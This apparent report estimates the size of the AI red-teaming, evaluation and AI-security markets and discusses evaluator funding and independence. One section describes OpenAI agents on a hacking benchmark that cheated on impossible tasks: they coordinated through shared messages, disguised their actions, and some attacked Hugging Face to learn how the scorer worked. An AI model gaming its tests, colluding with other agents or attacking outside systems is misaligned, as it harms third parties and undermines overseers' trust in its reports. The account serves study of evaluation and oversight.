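The best-funded outside tester is probably Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the technology ministry, which put its funding at £66 million a year in 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is much smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in the 2024 budget. Both amounts may have changed since.

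Reliable budget figures for the private evaluators are harder to find. An old post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduced in the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Apollo Research*, contains guesses of $5 million a year for METR and $15 million for Apollo. If those guesses are even roughly right, the British institute has about four times as much money as the two combined. The institute also funds private testing by giving money to METR, in addition to doing its own testing. A survey of companies' sales would leave out nearly all of this money.

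Despite its resources, the AI Security Institute does not think independent evaluations can yet certify a system as safe, because the science is "too nascent". It values them as a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses, and as a check on companies' claims.

Developers' own teams do far more testing than any outsider, but developers publish little about what it costs. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses 20% of its compute to monitor its own systems. OpenAI spends well over $1 billion a year on computing, so if that share applies to all of it, the monitoring would cost more than $200 million a year, over ten times the guessed budgets of METR and Apollo combined. Only part of that would count as evaluation, because monitoring agents at work is different from testing a model before release.

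Outside tests also take up employees' time. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* quotes Anthropic as saying that its early work with METR needed "significant science and engineering support" from its own staff. A commenter on that post who seems to have worked on the project blamed changes to Anthropic's systems, which made it hard to keep the model running for METR.

### A $400,000 investigation with no sale

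In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. Many discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

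OpenAI invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and obtained the messages, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short chunks of text that models process. Three people could not have read them, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI eventually let them process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit.

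This reading used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and METR took no payment. The three investigators spent a total of 18 person-days on site. At the £1,400 a day that Bulletproof lists for ordinary red teaming, that labour would cost about £25,000. The investigators also worked away from OpenAI's offices, but computing was still clearly the main expense.

The table shows how the investigation would appear in market figures under the actual arrangement and two hypothetical ones, assuming the investigators' time was worth $100,000 in total, including the analysis and writing they did elsewhere. It leaves out the time of OpenAI's own staff.

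| Arrangement | METR's revenue | OpenAI's spending, free credits included | METR's GVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee, free credits (what happened) | $0 | $400,000 | $0 or $100,000 |
| $100,000 fee, free credits | $100,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| $500,000 fee, METR buys the credits | $500,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 |

The investigators do the same work in every row, yet METR's revenue ranges from nothing to $500,000. In the last row, METR would pay $400,000 of the fee back to OpenAI for credits. GVA excludes bought-in computing, which is the largest cost of the investigation. In the first row, GVA depends on the accounting method. METR sold nothing, so a calculation based on sales gives zero, but national statisticians usually value a non-profit's free services by what they cost to produce, which would give $100,000 for the investigators' time.

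The $400,000 is an uncertain measure of spending because it is the price of the credits, and running the models presumably cost OpenAI less. A survey covering only OpenAI's payments to outside testers would record nothing.

### The dispute over independence

Outside evaluators can see unreleased models and internal records only as long as the developer allows it. Critics say this gives evaluators a reason to avoid offending the developer, while letting the developer advertise its openness. After the Hugging Face investigation, a commenter on the LessWrong forum, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, accused OpenAI of setting "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted the kind of access and editorial freedom that US plane crash investigators have.

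The terms did restrict the investigation. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted. The scope excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. METR says that, apart from cases marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

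METR refused payment but still faced some pressure. In a footnote, it admits worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and says this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. This supports the critics' main point, because the worry was about access and would have existed whoever paid.

But the investigation would have been far worse without that access. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the attack. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it supplied a broader set of 1,196, some of which they had already seen. Many messages contained the term "PHASEONE", which the investigators had assumed meant a stage of some project. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the cheating. The published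 findings were also not good publicity for OpenAI. For example, about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised.

Evaluators argue that they need even more access. Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees.

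Critics of that idea fear that evaluators would grow too close to the people they are meant to check. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays find it harder to criticise their hosts (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026). Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also says auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are useless without someone to explain them.

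OpenAI's latest agreements offer less access than evaluators want. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access in September 2026, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and they may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

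The evaluators have responded mainly with rules on disclosure. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and was refused, and an OpenAI oversight committee will receive its full findings. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how the restrictions affected its conclusions. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the project, perhaps so much that Apollo would be unable to say whether the safeguards work. These disclosures let readers discount a weak result, but they don't provide the missing evidence.

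Evaluators also disagree about payment. Apollo thinks that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in older industries. Brundage worries that auditors who depend on money from the companies they audit will drift towards weak standards, and he cites financial auditing as a warning. He has suggested a fund that the whole industry pays into, or a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research. Either would change the measured size of the market. If an industry fund paid for the tests that METR and AVERI now do for free, the market's revenue would rise even if nobody ran more tests.

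### Whether there are enough evaluators

Qualified people are scarce, partly because developers want to hire them too. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says it has to compete with frontier developers for staff who understand the latest safety research. A fee based on what evaluators cost would therefore depend heavily on the salaries developers pay.

Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because auditors cannot check work that none of them understands. By that standard, today's teams are far too small. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). Keeping six people at each of six developers all year would take 36 evaluators, more than METR's entire technical staff, and each team would cover only some of the risks.

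Lawmakers in Illinois, California and elsewhere are writing outside checks into law. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes lawmakers as "still learning about the pitfalls" of compulsory audits. The European Union has appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel that can warn regulators about dangerous models, but the panel does not replace teams that run tests.

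AI agents can do some of the work, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation. But the investigators found that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers and produced analysis that was hard to check. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, called the project a "slop-vestigation" for this reason, TNW reported. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge complained that flawed tools were making up for "completely inadequate human time". A version of the model that read the transcripts had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that the model reading them had misled them.

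## Published estimates for red teaming and evaluation

Most figures for "AI red teaming" or "AI evaluation" come from syndicated market reports, which research publishers sell to many buyers for a few thousand dollars a copy. Usually only the headline numbers are free. The Business Research Company's *AI Red Teaming Services Global Market Report 2026* estimates worldwide sales of AI red-teaming services at $1.75 billion in 2025 and $2.26 billion in 2026, and forecasts $6.17 billion for 2030. Technavio's *AI Red Teaming Solutions Market Analysis, Size, and Forecast 2026-2030* (2026) covers "solutions" and forecasts that sales will grow by $6.69 billion between 2025 and 2030, or 25.1% a year.

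Other reports cover a narrower or broader range of services. *Global LLM Penetration Testing Services Market Research Report 2026*, from Bosson Research (2026), covers only attempts to break into language models. P&S Intelligence's *AI Testing & Validation Market Size & Share Analysis* covers all kinds of AI testing, from checking that a system works to looking for bias. The Business Research Company's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Evaluation Platform Global Market Report 2026* and Technavio's *Model Evaluation And Benchmarking Tools Market Size 2025-2029* cover evaluation software. The Business Research Company also sells separate reports on evaluating language models and on tools for multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text.

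| Publisher | Scope | Base year | Value | Forecast | CAGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Business Research Company | AI red-teaming services | 2025 | $1.75 billion | $6.17 billion (2030) | 28.5% |
| Technavio | AI red-teaming software and services | 2025 | $3.2 billion (derived) | $9.9 billion (2030, derived) | 25.1% |
| Bosson Research | Penetration testing of language models | 2025 | $3.51 billion | Not public | 7.3% |
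| P&S Intelligence | AI testing and validation | 2025 | $0.84 billion | $3.11 billion (2032) | 20.6% |
| The Business Research Company | AI model evaluation platforms | 2025 | $1.86 billion | $6.24 billion (2030) | 27.5% |
| The Business Research Company | Language-model evaluation as a service | 2025 | $1.73 billion | $6.31 billion (2030) | 29.5% |
| The Business Research Company | Multimodal evaluation tools | 2025 | $2.84 billion | $3.3 billion (2026) | 16.4% |
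| Technavio | Model evaluation and benchmarking tools | 2024 | $12.6 billion (derived) | $28.6 billion (2029, derived) | 17.9% |

### Technavio's missing starting value

Technavio's headline for red teaming gives the increase in sales but not the level from which they start. The growth rate is enough to recover it. If sales in 2025 are V, sales in 2030 are V × 1.251^5, and the increase is the difference between the two:

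V × (1.251^5 − 1) = $6.69 billion

V = $6.69 billion ÷ 2.064 = $3.24 billion

The market would therefore be worth about $3.2 billion in 2025 and $9.9 billion in 2030. Rounding in the growth rate changes the 2025 value by only about $10 million. The dates matter more, because Technavio also describes the same increase as happening "during 2026-2030". Sales in 2026 would be $4.6 billion if the increase took four years, but $4.0 billion if it took five and the first year's growth was 23.4%, Technavio's figure. Five years is the better reading because Technavio names 2025 as its base year, and a reseller's listing for Technavio's *Global AI Red Teaming Solutions Market 2026-2030* dates the increase from 2025 to 2030.

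Technavio's implied market size for 2030 is about 60% higher than the $6.17 billion that The Business Research Company forecasts. The two estimates seem to roughly agree only if Technavio's $6.69 billion is mistaken for the size of the market in 2030.

### Whether software explains the gap

Technavio's figure for 2025 is nearly twice The Business Research Company's. Judging by the reports' names, this may be because The Business Research Company covers services, while Technavio covers "solutions", which it divides into software and services. Technavio values the software at $1.58 billion in 2024. It does not publish the total for that year, but if the market grew by 23.4% in 2025, the rate Technavio expects for 2026, the 2024 total was about $2.6 billion, including about $1.05 billion for services.

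The Business Research Company's *AI Red Teaming Services Global Market Report 2025* gives $1.36 billion for services in 2024. Removing software from Technavio's estimate therefore more than closes the gap, though the result depends on the growth assumed for 2025. At 10% growth, Technavio's services come to $1.37 billion, almost the same as The Business Research Company's figure, and at 40% to only about $0.7 billion.

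The difference in scope is large enough to explain the gap, but both figures could still be wrong. The two publishers each list 20 vendors, and only four appear on both lists: Booz Allen Hamilton, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The Business Research Company names all of the Big Four accountancy firms, while Technavio names none. The lists cover leading companies and may leave out many others, but similar totals for such different groups of firms could easily be a coincidence. The line between services and software is also blurred. The Business Research Company includes "related goods sold by the service provider" and lists Mindgard, which mainly sells software.

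Other evidence suggests both figures may be too high. P&S Intelligence attributes 75% of its $840 million market estimate to software, which leaves $210 million for all AI testing services. The Business Research Company's figure for red-teaming services alone is more than eight times that amount.

Technavio's estimate that customers spent $1.58 billion on AI red-teaming software in 2024 is also hard to reconcile with what buyers have paid for the companies that make it. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, one of Technavio's 20 vendors, for $700 million, less than half that amount. Start-ups of that size could hardly account for most of the spending, so much of it would have to go to large companies such as Google and Microsoft, which don't report sales of AI red teaming in their accounts.

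Prices provide another rough check. At Software Secured's starting price of $10,800, spending of $1.75 billion would buy about 162,000 tests a year. If each test took one person two weeks, the work would occupy about 6,500 testers full time. Larger contracts would mean fewer tests, but 6,500 is still a lot of testers for a field where employers complain of a shortage.

### Conventional security work under an AI label

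Conventional red teaming of networks, buildings and staff is a larger and older business. DIResearch's *Global Red Teaming Service Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* values it at $6.7 billion in 2025 and forecasts $15.6 billion for 2032. *Global Red Teaming Service Market Insights, Forecast to 2030* gives $5.61 billion for 2024 and growth of 12% a year, which implies about $6.3 billion in 2025. The two estimates are close but may not be independent, because both reports list the same 28 suppliers in the same order. One report may have drawn on the other, or both on a common source.

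Counting 26% of the $6.7 billion as AI red teaming would produce The Business Research Company's $1.75 billion estimate, even if none of that money paid for testing AI systems. There is no proof that the company did this, but its categories would allow it because they consist of services that a customer using no AI could buy. Its "adversarial attack simulation" category is divided into simulated phishing, malware, ransomware, denial-of-service attacks and insider threats. Its penetration testing category covers networks, websites, mobile apps, cloud systems and attempts to deceive staff.

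A third kind of red teaming, continuous automated red teaming, uses software to attack a company's defences repeatedly instead of once or twice a year. 360iResearch's *Continuous Automated Red Teaming Market* estimates this market at $495 million in 2024 and $647 million in 2025, and forecasts $2.65 billion in 2030. Some of the software uses AI to plan its attacks, so a vendor could reasonably call it "AI red teaming", but its usual targets are networks, cloud systems and employees. Adding this market to the market for testing AI systems would mix tests of AI with tests that use AI to attack other targets.

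Many of the same firms appear as vendors in several of these markets.

| Firm | AI services (The Business Research Company) | AI software and services (Technavio) | Conventional (DIResearch) | Continuous automated (360iResearch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CrowdStrike | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bishop Fox | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deloitte | Yes | No | Yes | No |
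| Rapid7 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A firm can legitimately appear in more than one column. CrowdStrike, for example, sells both AI red teaming and conventional exercises, but dividing its sales between them is difficult. If a security firm charges a bank $60,000 for a ten-day exercise, and its testers spend eight days on the bank's network and two on the bank's chatbot, AI red teaming accounts for $12,000 of the fee, measured by time. An analyst who knew only that the exercise included AI might count the full $60,000, five times that share, while an analyst at another publisher might count the same $60,000 as conventional red teaming.

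Bosson's estimate raises the same suspicion. It covers only penetration tests of language models, yet it is twice The Business Research Company's figure for all AI red-teaming services. Bosson names 16 vendors, mostly small or medium-sized security firms, and three of them (DataArt, Kroll and Rootshell) also appear in DIResearch's list for conventional red teaming. If the 16 firms made all the sales, they would earn an average of $219 million a year each from these tests. Bosson also expects growth of only 7.3% a year, slower than either forecast for conventional red teaming, which is odd for a service that hardly existed before 2023.

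The definition of revenue can also widen a market. The Business Research Company includes money that enterprises gain from "sales, grants, or donations". Taken literally, this could include the donations that support METR. But the same definition restricts the market to goods and services that organisations trade or sell to consumers, so it is unclear how the company treats non-profits.

### Evaluation tools: similar vendors, very different totals

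The estimates for evaluation software differ far more. Technavio forecasts that sales will rise by $16.07 billion between 2024 and 2029, growing 17.9% a year. By the same calculation as before, this implies sales of 16.07 ÷ (1.179^5 − 1), or $12.6 billion, in 2024. Technavio expects 15.9% growth in the first year, which would bring the market to $14.6 billion in 2025, almost eight times The Business Research Company's figure for evaluation platforms and 17 times P&S Intelligence's for all AI testing.

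Eleven of the 15 companies Technavio names, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Scale AI, also appear in The Business Research Company's list of 20. Differences in vendor coverage therefore cannot explain much of the gap between their estimates. The publishers presumably count very different shares of these companies' sales. For Weights & Biases, another of Technavio's 15, evaluation brought in only about 2% of revenue at the end of 2024, so counting all of its revenue would give a far larger figure than counting evaluation alone. Large cloud companies include evaluation tools in much bigger AI platforms, so analysts have even more freedom in choosing what to count.

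Both lists also include Anthropic, whose main business is selling its own models. The Business Research Company's list of "major companies" includes MLflow, a free open-source project.

The Business Research Company's own estimates do not fit together well either. Its 2025 figure for multimodal evaluation tools is about $1 billion higher than its figure for model evaluation platforms in general, although multimodal tools are one kind of model evaluation tool. The company may define "platform" narrowly and leave out many tools. But it divides evaluation platforms into five types of marketing product (recommendation engines, customer analytics, personalisation, campaign management and pricing software), so the list may have come from a report on another subject.

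Three of the company's forecasts are also very similar. For 2025 it values red-teaming services at $1.75 billion, language-model evaluation at $1.73 billion and evaluation platforms at $1.86 billion. For 2030 all three figures are between $6.17 billion and $6.31 billion. A common formula seems more likely than three young markets happening to have nearly the same size and growth rate.

Estimates can differ widely even for markets with the same name. Observability platforms, software that records how a language-model application behaves in use, are closely related to evaluation tools. The Business Research Company estimates sales of these platforms at $1.97 billion in 2025. Market.us Scoop's *LLM Observability Platform Market Reflects Massive Growth at 31.8%* gives $673 million for the same year, about a third as much.

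### How publishers make and sell the reports

The publishers describe a similar process. Analysts define a market, list its vendors and collect information from company accounts, press releases, government statistics and interviews. They estimate the market's total size, break it down by product, customer and region, and forecast each part. They then compare the results with other data, which they call triangulation, and sell the report through their own websites and resellers.

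Prices vary by publisher and licence. The Business Research Company charges $4,490 for one user and $8,490 for a whole enterprise. Technavio charges $2,500 to $4,000 for its red-teaming report, and Bosson Research charges $2,980 for 119 pages. A publisher can keep costs down by using one template for many subjects, and the public descriptions contain plenty of evidence that publishers do this. DIResearch lists customs databases, which track goods, among its sources and promises a chapter on the "North America Passenger Red Teaming Service". Bosson's chapter outline covers the production capacity and main producing countries of penetration testing, which are categories for manufactured goods.

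Some sales pages omit their market estimates. LP Information's *Global Artificial Intelligence (AI) Security Testing and Evaluation Platform Market Growth* (2024) describes growth "from US$ million in 2024 to US$ million in 2030", with the values missing. The page for LP Information's *Global AI and LLM Penetration Testing Service Market Growth* has similar gaps, including one for the combined market share of the two largest companies. The publisher may be keeping the numbers for paying customers, but it also says that the 2024 report "requires updating with new data" and will reach the buyer within 48 hours of an order, so at least some of the work apparently happens after the sale.

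The same numbers can also appear under several titles. DIResearch also sells its figures for conventional red teaming, identical to the nearest $10,000, in its *Global Red Teaming Service Market Research Report*. Someone averaging published estimates could easily count the same one twice.

The publishers can fairly reply that their sales pages leave out most of their work. Technavio says it consults suppliers, distributors, industry experts and executives, then checks its results against its own databases. 360iResearch says it interviews heads of security and threat analysts, surveys security staff, compares its findings with vendors' product plans and demonstrations, and has senior analysts review them. The people these firms consult may share sales figures or budgets that outsiders could not find. LP Information claims "hundreds of bottom-up qualitative and quantitative market inputs".

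A paying customer also gets much more detail. The contents list for Technavio's red-teaming report includes the 2025 market size, a definition of the market, checklists of what it includes and excludes, and a description of how the analysts validated their results. A buyer could use these to see whether Technavio counted all of Microsoft's security software or only one red-teaming tool. The Business Research Company promises end notes for its data and up to eight hours of access to a consultant.

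*Global Red Teaming Service Market Insights* includes red-teaming revenue for each of 28 suppliers from 2019 to 2024. Deloitte, the first supplier on the list, does not publish its red-teaming revenue, so the figure must come from a confidential source or an estimate. Such a table could still be the most valuable part of any report, because a buyer who had worked at one of the suppliers could check that supplier's figures.

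### What a reader can check

The publishers' arithmetic is mostly sound. The Business Research Company's starting values, end values and growth rates agree apart from rounding, as do those of P&S Intelligence and DIResearch. This shows only that the forecasts follow from the starting values, so any error in a starting value carries through to the 2030 forecast.

A reader can also look for contradictions. Technavio's report on evaluation tools gives $5.38 billion as the value of the software segment in both 2019 and 2023. Its report on red teaming gives 42.5% as North America's share of the growth in one place and as the region's growth rate in another. Technavio also lists Microsoft's purchase of Avere Systems, a data storage company, as news from August 2025, but Microsoft announced it in January 2018. Mistakes like these don't prove that the market sizes are wrong, but they suggest that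 nobody checked the public text carefully.

The starting value is almost impossible to check from outside. Neither Technavio nor 360iResearch publicly states how many people it interviewed, how many vendors disclosed their sales, or how it divided the sales of firms with several businesses. The estimates also have no margins of error. DIResearch puts the 2025 market at $6,714.74 million, to the nearest $10,000, although the other report with the same suppliers implies a total about $430 million lower.

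### Two editions of one report

Comparing successive editions of a report shows whether its publisher changes its estimates when new information arrives. The Business Research Company's 2025 edition on AI red-teaming services forecast $1.75 billion for 2025 and $4.80 billion for 2029, with growth of 28.6% a year. The 2026 edition forecasts $6.17 billion for 2030, which is exactly the earlier 2029 forecast plus one more year of growth at that rate. The 2025 figure also stayed at $1.75 billion, although 2025 was now the base year and no longer a forecast.

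The Business Research Company's reports on language-model evaluation follow the same pattern. Its *Large Language Model Evaluation As A Service Global Market Report 2025* forecast $1.73 billion for 2025 and $4.88 billion for 2029, growing at 29.6% a year. The next edition kept the 2025 figure and forecast $6.31 billion for 2030, close to the $6.32 billion that another year of growth at 29.6% would give.

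Both totals would probably have changed at least a little if analysts had collected actual sales for 2025, so they appear to have extended their earlier projections by a year instead. The text of the red-teaming report changed more than its numbers. The new edition adds coverage of Taiwan and Southeast Asia and gives different reasons for growth, but it lists the same 20 vendors in the same order. Both editions cite a rise in deepfake attacks as evidence of growing demand, although testing a bank's chatbot would do little to stop a criminal from faking a customer's voice.

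A more charitable explanation for the unchanged numbers is that the two editions came out too close together for full-year sales to be available. The 2025 edition mentions a product launch from May 2025, so they may be only a few months apart. The company also promises to update each report with the latest data after a customer orders it, so a buyer might receive different figures from those on the sales page. Journalists and investors who quote the free headline figure would still be using the old numbers.

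## Estimates for AI security and assurance as a whole

The most widely quoted forecasts cover categories broader than testing. They group a red-team test of a bank's chatbot with software that blocks hostile messages, records what AI agents do or controls which AI tools employees use. Gartner calls its category "securing AI", Dell'Oro tracks "AI systems security", and several publishers of syndicated reports use AI TRiSM (AI trust, risk and security management). The $276 billion forecast covers a still broader category, "AI assurance technology".

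### Gartner's market for securing AI

Gartner expects spending to grow by 83% in 2026, to $2.84 billion, and by 68.7% in 2027, to $4.78 billion. It expects almost $7.7 billion in 2028. The 2026 figures imply that spending was about $1.55 billion in 2025.

According to Tarre (2026), in *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027*, the category covers tools that protect AI models, applications and a company's internal use of AI, but not AI for cybersecurity. The examples in the last column below are illustrations, not Gartner's definitions.

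| Segment | 2026 | 2027 | What a bank might buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | $508 million | $851 million | A filter that blocks hostile messages to its chatbot |
| AI usage control | $433 million | $749 million | Limits on which AI services its staff can use |
| AI governance platforms | $275 million | $462 million | A register of its AI systems and who approved them |
| AI gateways | $251 million | $429 million | A checkpoint between its applications and outside models |
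| Other | $1,368 million | $2,292 million | Unspecified |

None of Gartner's named segments is for testing. Software that attacks a chatbot before launch might belong under application security or "other", which together make up two-thirds of spending in 2026, so testing could account for anything from almost nothing to $1.9 billion. Gartner describes the category as software and platforms, so testing done by a security firm's staff may not count. The Business Research Company's estimate for red-teaming services in 2026 is about 80% as large as Gartner's estimate for the whole category.

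Conventional cybersecurity gives a rough idea of how much of a security market goes to testing. MarketsandMarkets' *Penetration Testing Market* values penetration testing worldwide at $1.98 billion in 2025, which is less than Bosson Research's estimate for penetration tests of language models alone. According to McKinsey, organisations spent about $200 billion on cybersecurity in 2024, and about 65% of that, or $130 billion, went to outside suppliers. Penetration testing was therefore about 1.5% of spending on outside suppliers. The same share of Gartner's 2027 forecast would be $72 million.

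AI testing may well warrant a larger share, because AI systems are less predictable than ordinary software and many buyers are installing their first one. But even at ten times the share, testing would come to about $720 million.

### Dell'Oro's forecast from zero

Dell'Oro expects its category to reach nearly $8 billion in 2030. ISE Magazine reports that Dell'Oro also expects businesses to spend about $400 billion on AI systems that year, so security would account for about 2% of the total. If Dell'Oro's forecast rests on that ratio, each extra percentage point would add $4 billion.

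Other analysts use very different ratios. Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* puts governance software alone at 7% of AI software spending, or $15.8 billion, in 2030. According to IT-Online, Grand View Research, a publisher of syndicated reports, forecast $1.4 billion for AI governance in the same year, about an eleventh of Forrester's figure.

Unlike Gartner, Dell'Oro explicitly includes testing, with "AI validation and red teaming" as one of its five product areas. If the five areas were equal in size, testing would account for $1.6 billion of the 2030 forecast. Its share is probably smaller, because Dell'Oro expects vendors to compete mainly over software that monitors and controls AI systems in use.

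Dell'Oro estimates a market of virtually zero in the same year that Gartner estimates $2.8 billion. Scope explains some of the difference. Dell'Oro separates its category from the wider field of AI security and governance, so it probably excludes Gartner's governance platforms and usage controls. But Gartner's application security segment covers much the same ground as Dell'Oro's category, and Gartner values that segment alone at $508 million. Dell'Oro may be leaving out AI protection that vendors include in larger packages.

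Using 2024 data, McKinsey valued a segment that it also calls "securing AI" at $122 million and expected it to reach $255 million by 2027, about a nineteenth of Gartner's forecast for that year. McKinsey made its estimate before many companies had started using AI agents, so it is probably too low by now. McKinsey also estimated a "total addressable market", or potential demand, of $10 billion to $15 billion, around 100 times the sales it counted.

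Dell'Oro's forecast is ambitious but has a partial precedent. Sales of software that protects cloud-based applications reached nearly $4 billion in 2025 after growing by more than 60% a year for five years, so they must have been below $400 million in 2020. AI systems security would have to reach twice that size in about the same time, starting from a lower base.

### AI TRiSM and a borrowed name

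MarketsandMarkets' *AI TRiSM Market worth $11.61 billion by 2031* (2026) puts the market for AI trust, risk and security management (TRiSM) at $3.09 billion in 2026. The full report, *AI Trust, Risk, and Security Management (AI TRiSM) Market*, covers two groups of products (governance, risk and compliance tools; security and runtime protection) as well as managed services.

Grand View Research's *AI Trust, Risk And Security Management Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis* forecasts a market of $7.44 billion in 2030. The largest segment is explainability tools, which help people understand why a model gave a particular answer. The others are software for running models, detection of unusual data, data protection and application security. As evidence of demand, Grand View cites an investment in Resistant AI, a company that protects banks from fraud and money laundering. The company's work is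 largely AI used for security, which Gartner deliberately excludes.

Neither publisher has a segment for testing. Grand View attributes about 70% of 2024 revenue to "solutions", so work by human testers would fall within the remaining 30%, along with every other service. MarketsandMarkets' *AI Red Teaming Market worth $1.92 billion by 2031* (2026) implies that red teaming would be about a sixth the size of the TRiSM market in 2031, though the publisher may not count all red teaming as TRiSM.

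Two more publishers estimate the TRiSM market. Technavio expects it to grow by $4.29 billion between 2024 and 2029, and Market.us' *AI Trust, Risk and Security Management Market to hit USD 8.4 billion* forecasts the market's size in 2033. The 2026 value implied by each forecast can be calculated from its growth rate.

| Source | Category | 2026 | Annual growth | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
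| Gartner | Securing AI | $2.8 billion | 68.7% (2027) | $7.7 billion (2028) |
| Dell'Oro | AI systems security | Virtually zero | Undefined | Nearly $8 billion (2030) |
| MarketsandMarkets | AI TRiSM | $3.1 billion | 30.3% | $11.6 billion (2031) |
| Grand View Research | AI TRiSM | $3.4 billion (derived) | 21.6% | $7.4 billion (2030) |
| Technavio | AI TRiSM | $3.1 billion (derived) | 26.4% | $6.2 billion (2029, derived) |
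| Market.us | AI TRiSM | $3.0 billion (derived) | 16.0% | $8.4 billion (2033) |

The four TRiSM estimates for 2026 are very close, much closer than the estimates for red teaming. This agreement is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it looks, because the publishers do not seem to be measuring the same companies. Grand View profiles ten vendors, including AT&T, Moody's Analytics and SAP, but only IBM is also among the 11 that MarketsandMarkets highlights. Publishers can also see one another's free headline figures, so their estimates may not be independent.

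Events have barely changed Grand View's forecast for 2030 either. One News Page's *Global AI Trust Risk and Security Management Research*, which seems to describe an earlier edition of Grand View's report, puts the market at $1.96 billion in 2023 and the same $7.44 billion in 2030.

The trade press also confuses the names of these markets. MarketsandMarkets announced its TRiSM forecast on August 25, 2026, and Gartner announced its forecast for "securing AI" the next day. *Market for securing AI set to balloon to $11.61 billion by 2031*, in SecurityWorldMarket, then used Gartner's term for the MarketsandMarkets forecast. *Booming Market for Securing AI Predicted at 21.6% CAGR to 2030*, in a&s Adria, did the same with Grand View's TRiSM forecast.

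Gartner's $7.7 billion for 2028 and MarketsandMarkets' $11.61 billion for 2031 cover different categories, so they do not form a single forecast. If they were joined, growth would appear to fall from about 60% a year to 15%, a slowdown that neither firm predicts and that comes entirely from the change of category. MarketsandMarkets' own growth rate gives only $5.2 billion for 2028.

MarketsandMarkets also sells forecasts for narrower categories that overlap with TRiSM. It puts the market for AI agent security, including red-teaming tools, at $1.65 billion in 2026. *Shadow AI Risk & Governance Market worth $8.64 billion by 2032* (2026) puts the market for managing the risks of "shadow AI", which usually means AI that employees use without permission, at $1.39 billion. Adding both to the TRiSM estimate would give $6.1 billion, but a product that controls what agents and employees do could count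 towards all three.

### Juniper's $276 billion

Juniper Ventures' forecast is on another scale. The firm expected sales of AI assurance technology to rise from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030:

(276 ÷ 1.6)^(1/7) − 1 = 1.09, or about 109% a year

Sales would have to more than double every year for seven years. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways adopted Juniper's definition in their policy memo and divided the technology into five areas, with examples of their own:

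- **Alignment:** techniques that make AI systems pursue their developers' goals, such as using AI to automate alignment research.
- **Security for AI systems and infrastructure:** encryption for model weights, for instance, or tamper-proof enclosures for chips.
- **Auditing tools:** bias tests, red teaming, software for looking inside models, and inspections of data centres.
- **Risk management:** software that monitors AI systems, produces compliance reports or helps a company respond to incidents.
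- **Digital authentication:** watermarks for AI-generated content, identity tags for AI agents, and content moderation.

Most testing would fall under auditing tools, but that area also includes other work, such as checking whether a company protects whistleblowers. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways add that the definition covers technologies that "do not yet exist or are still in their infancy". Some of the $276 billion would therefore come from products that are not yet on sale.

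Their memo does not explain how Juniper's model works. It gives no number of buyers, no prices and no split between the five areas, so the forecast can only be checked against outside evidence.

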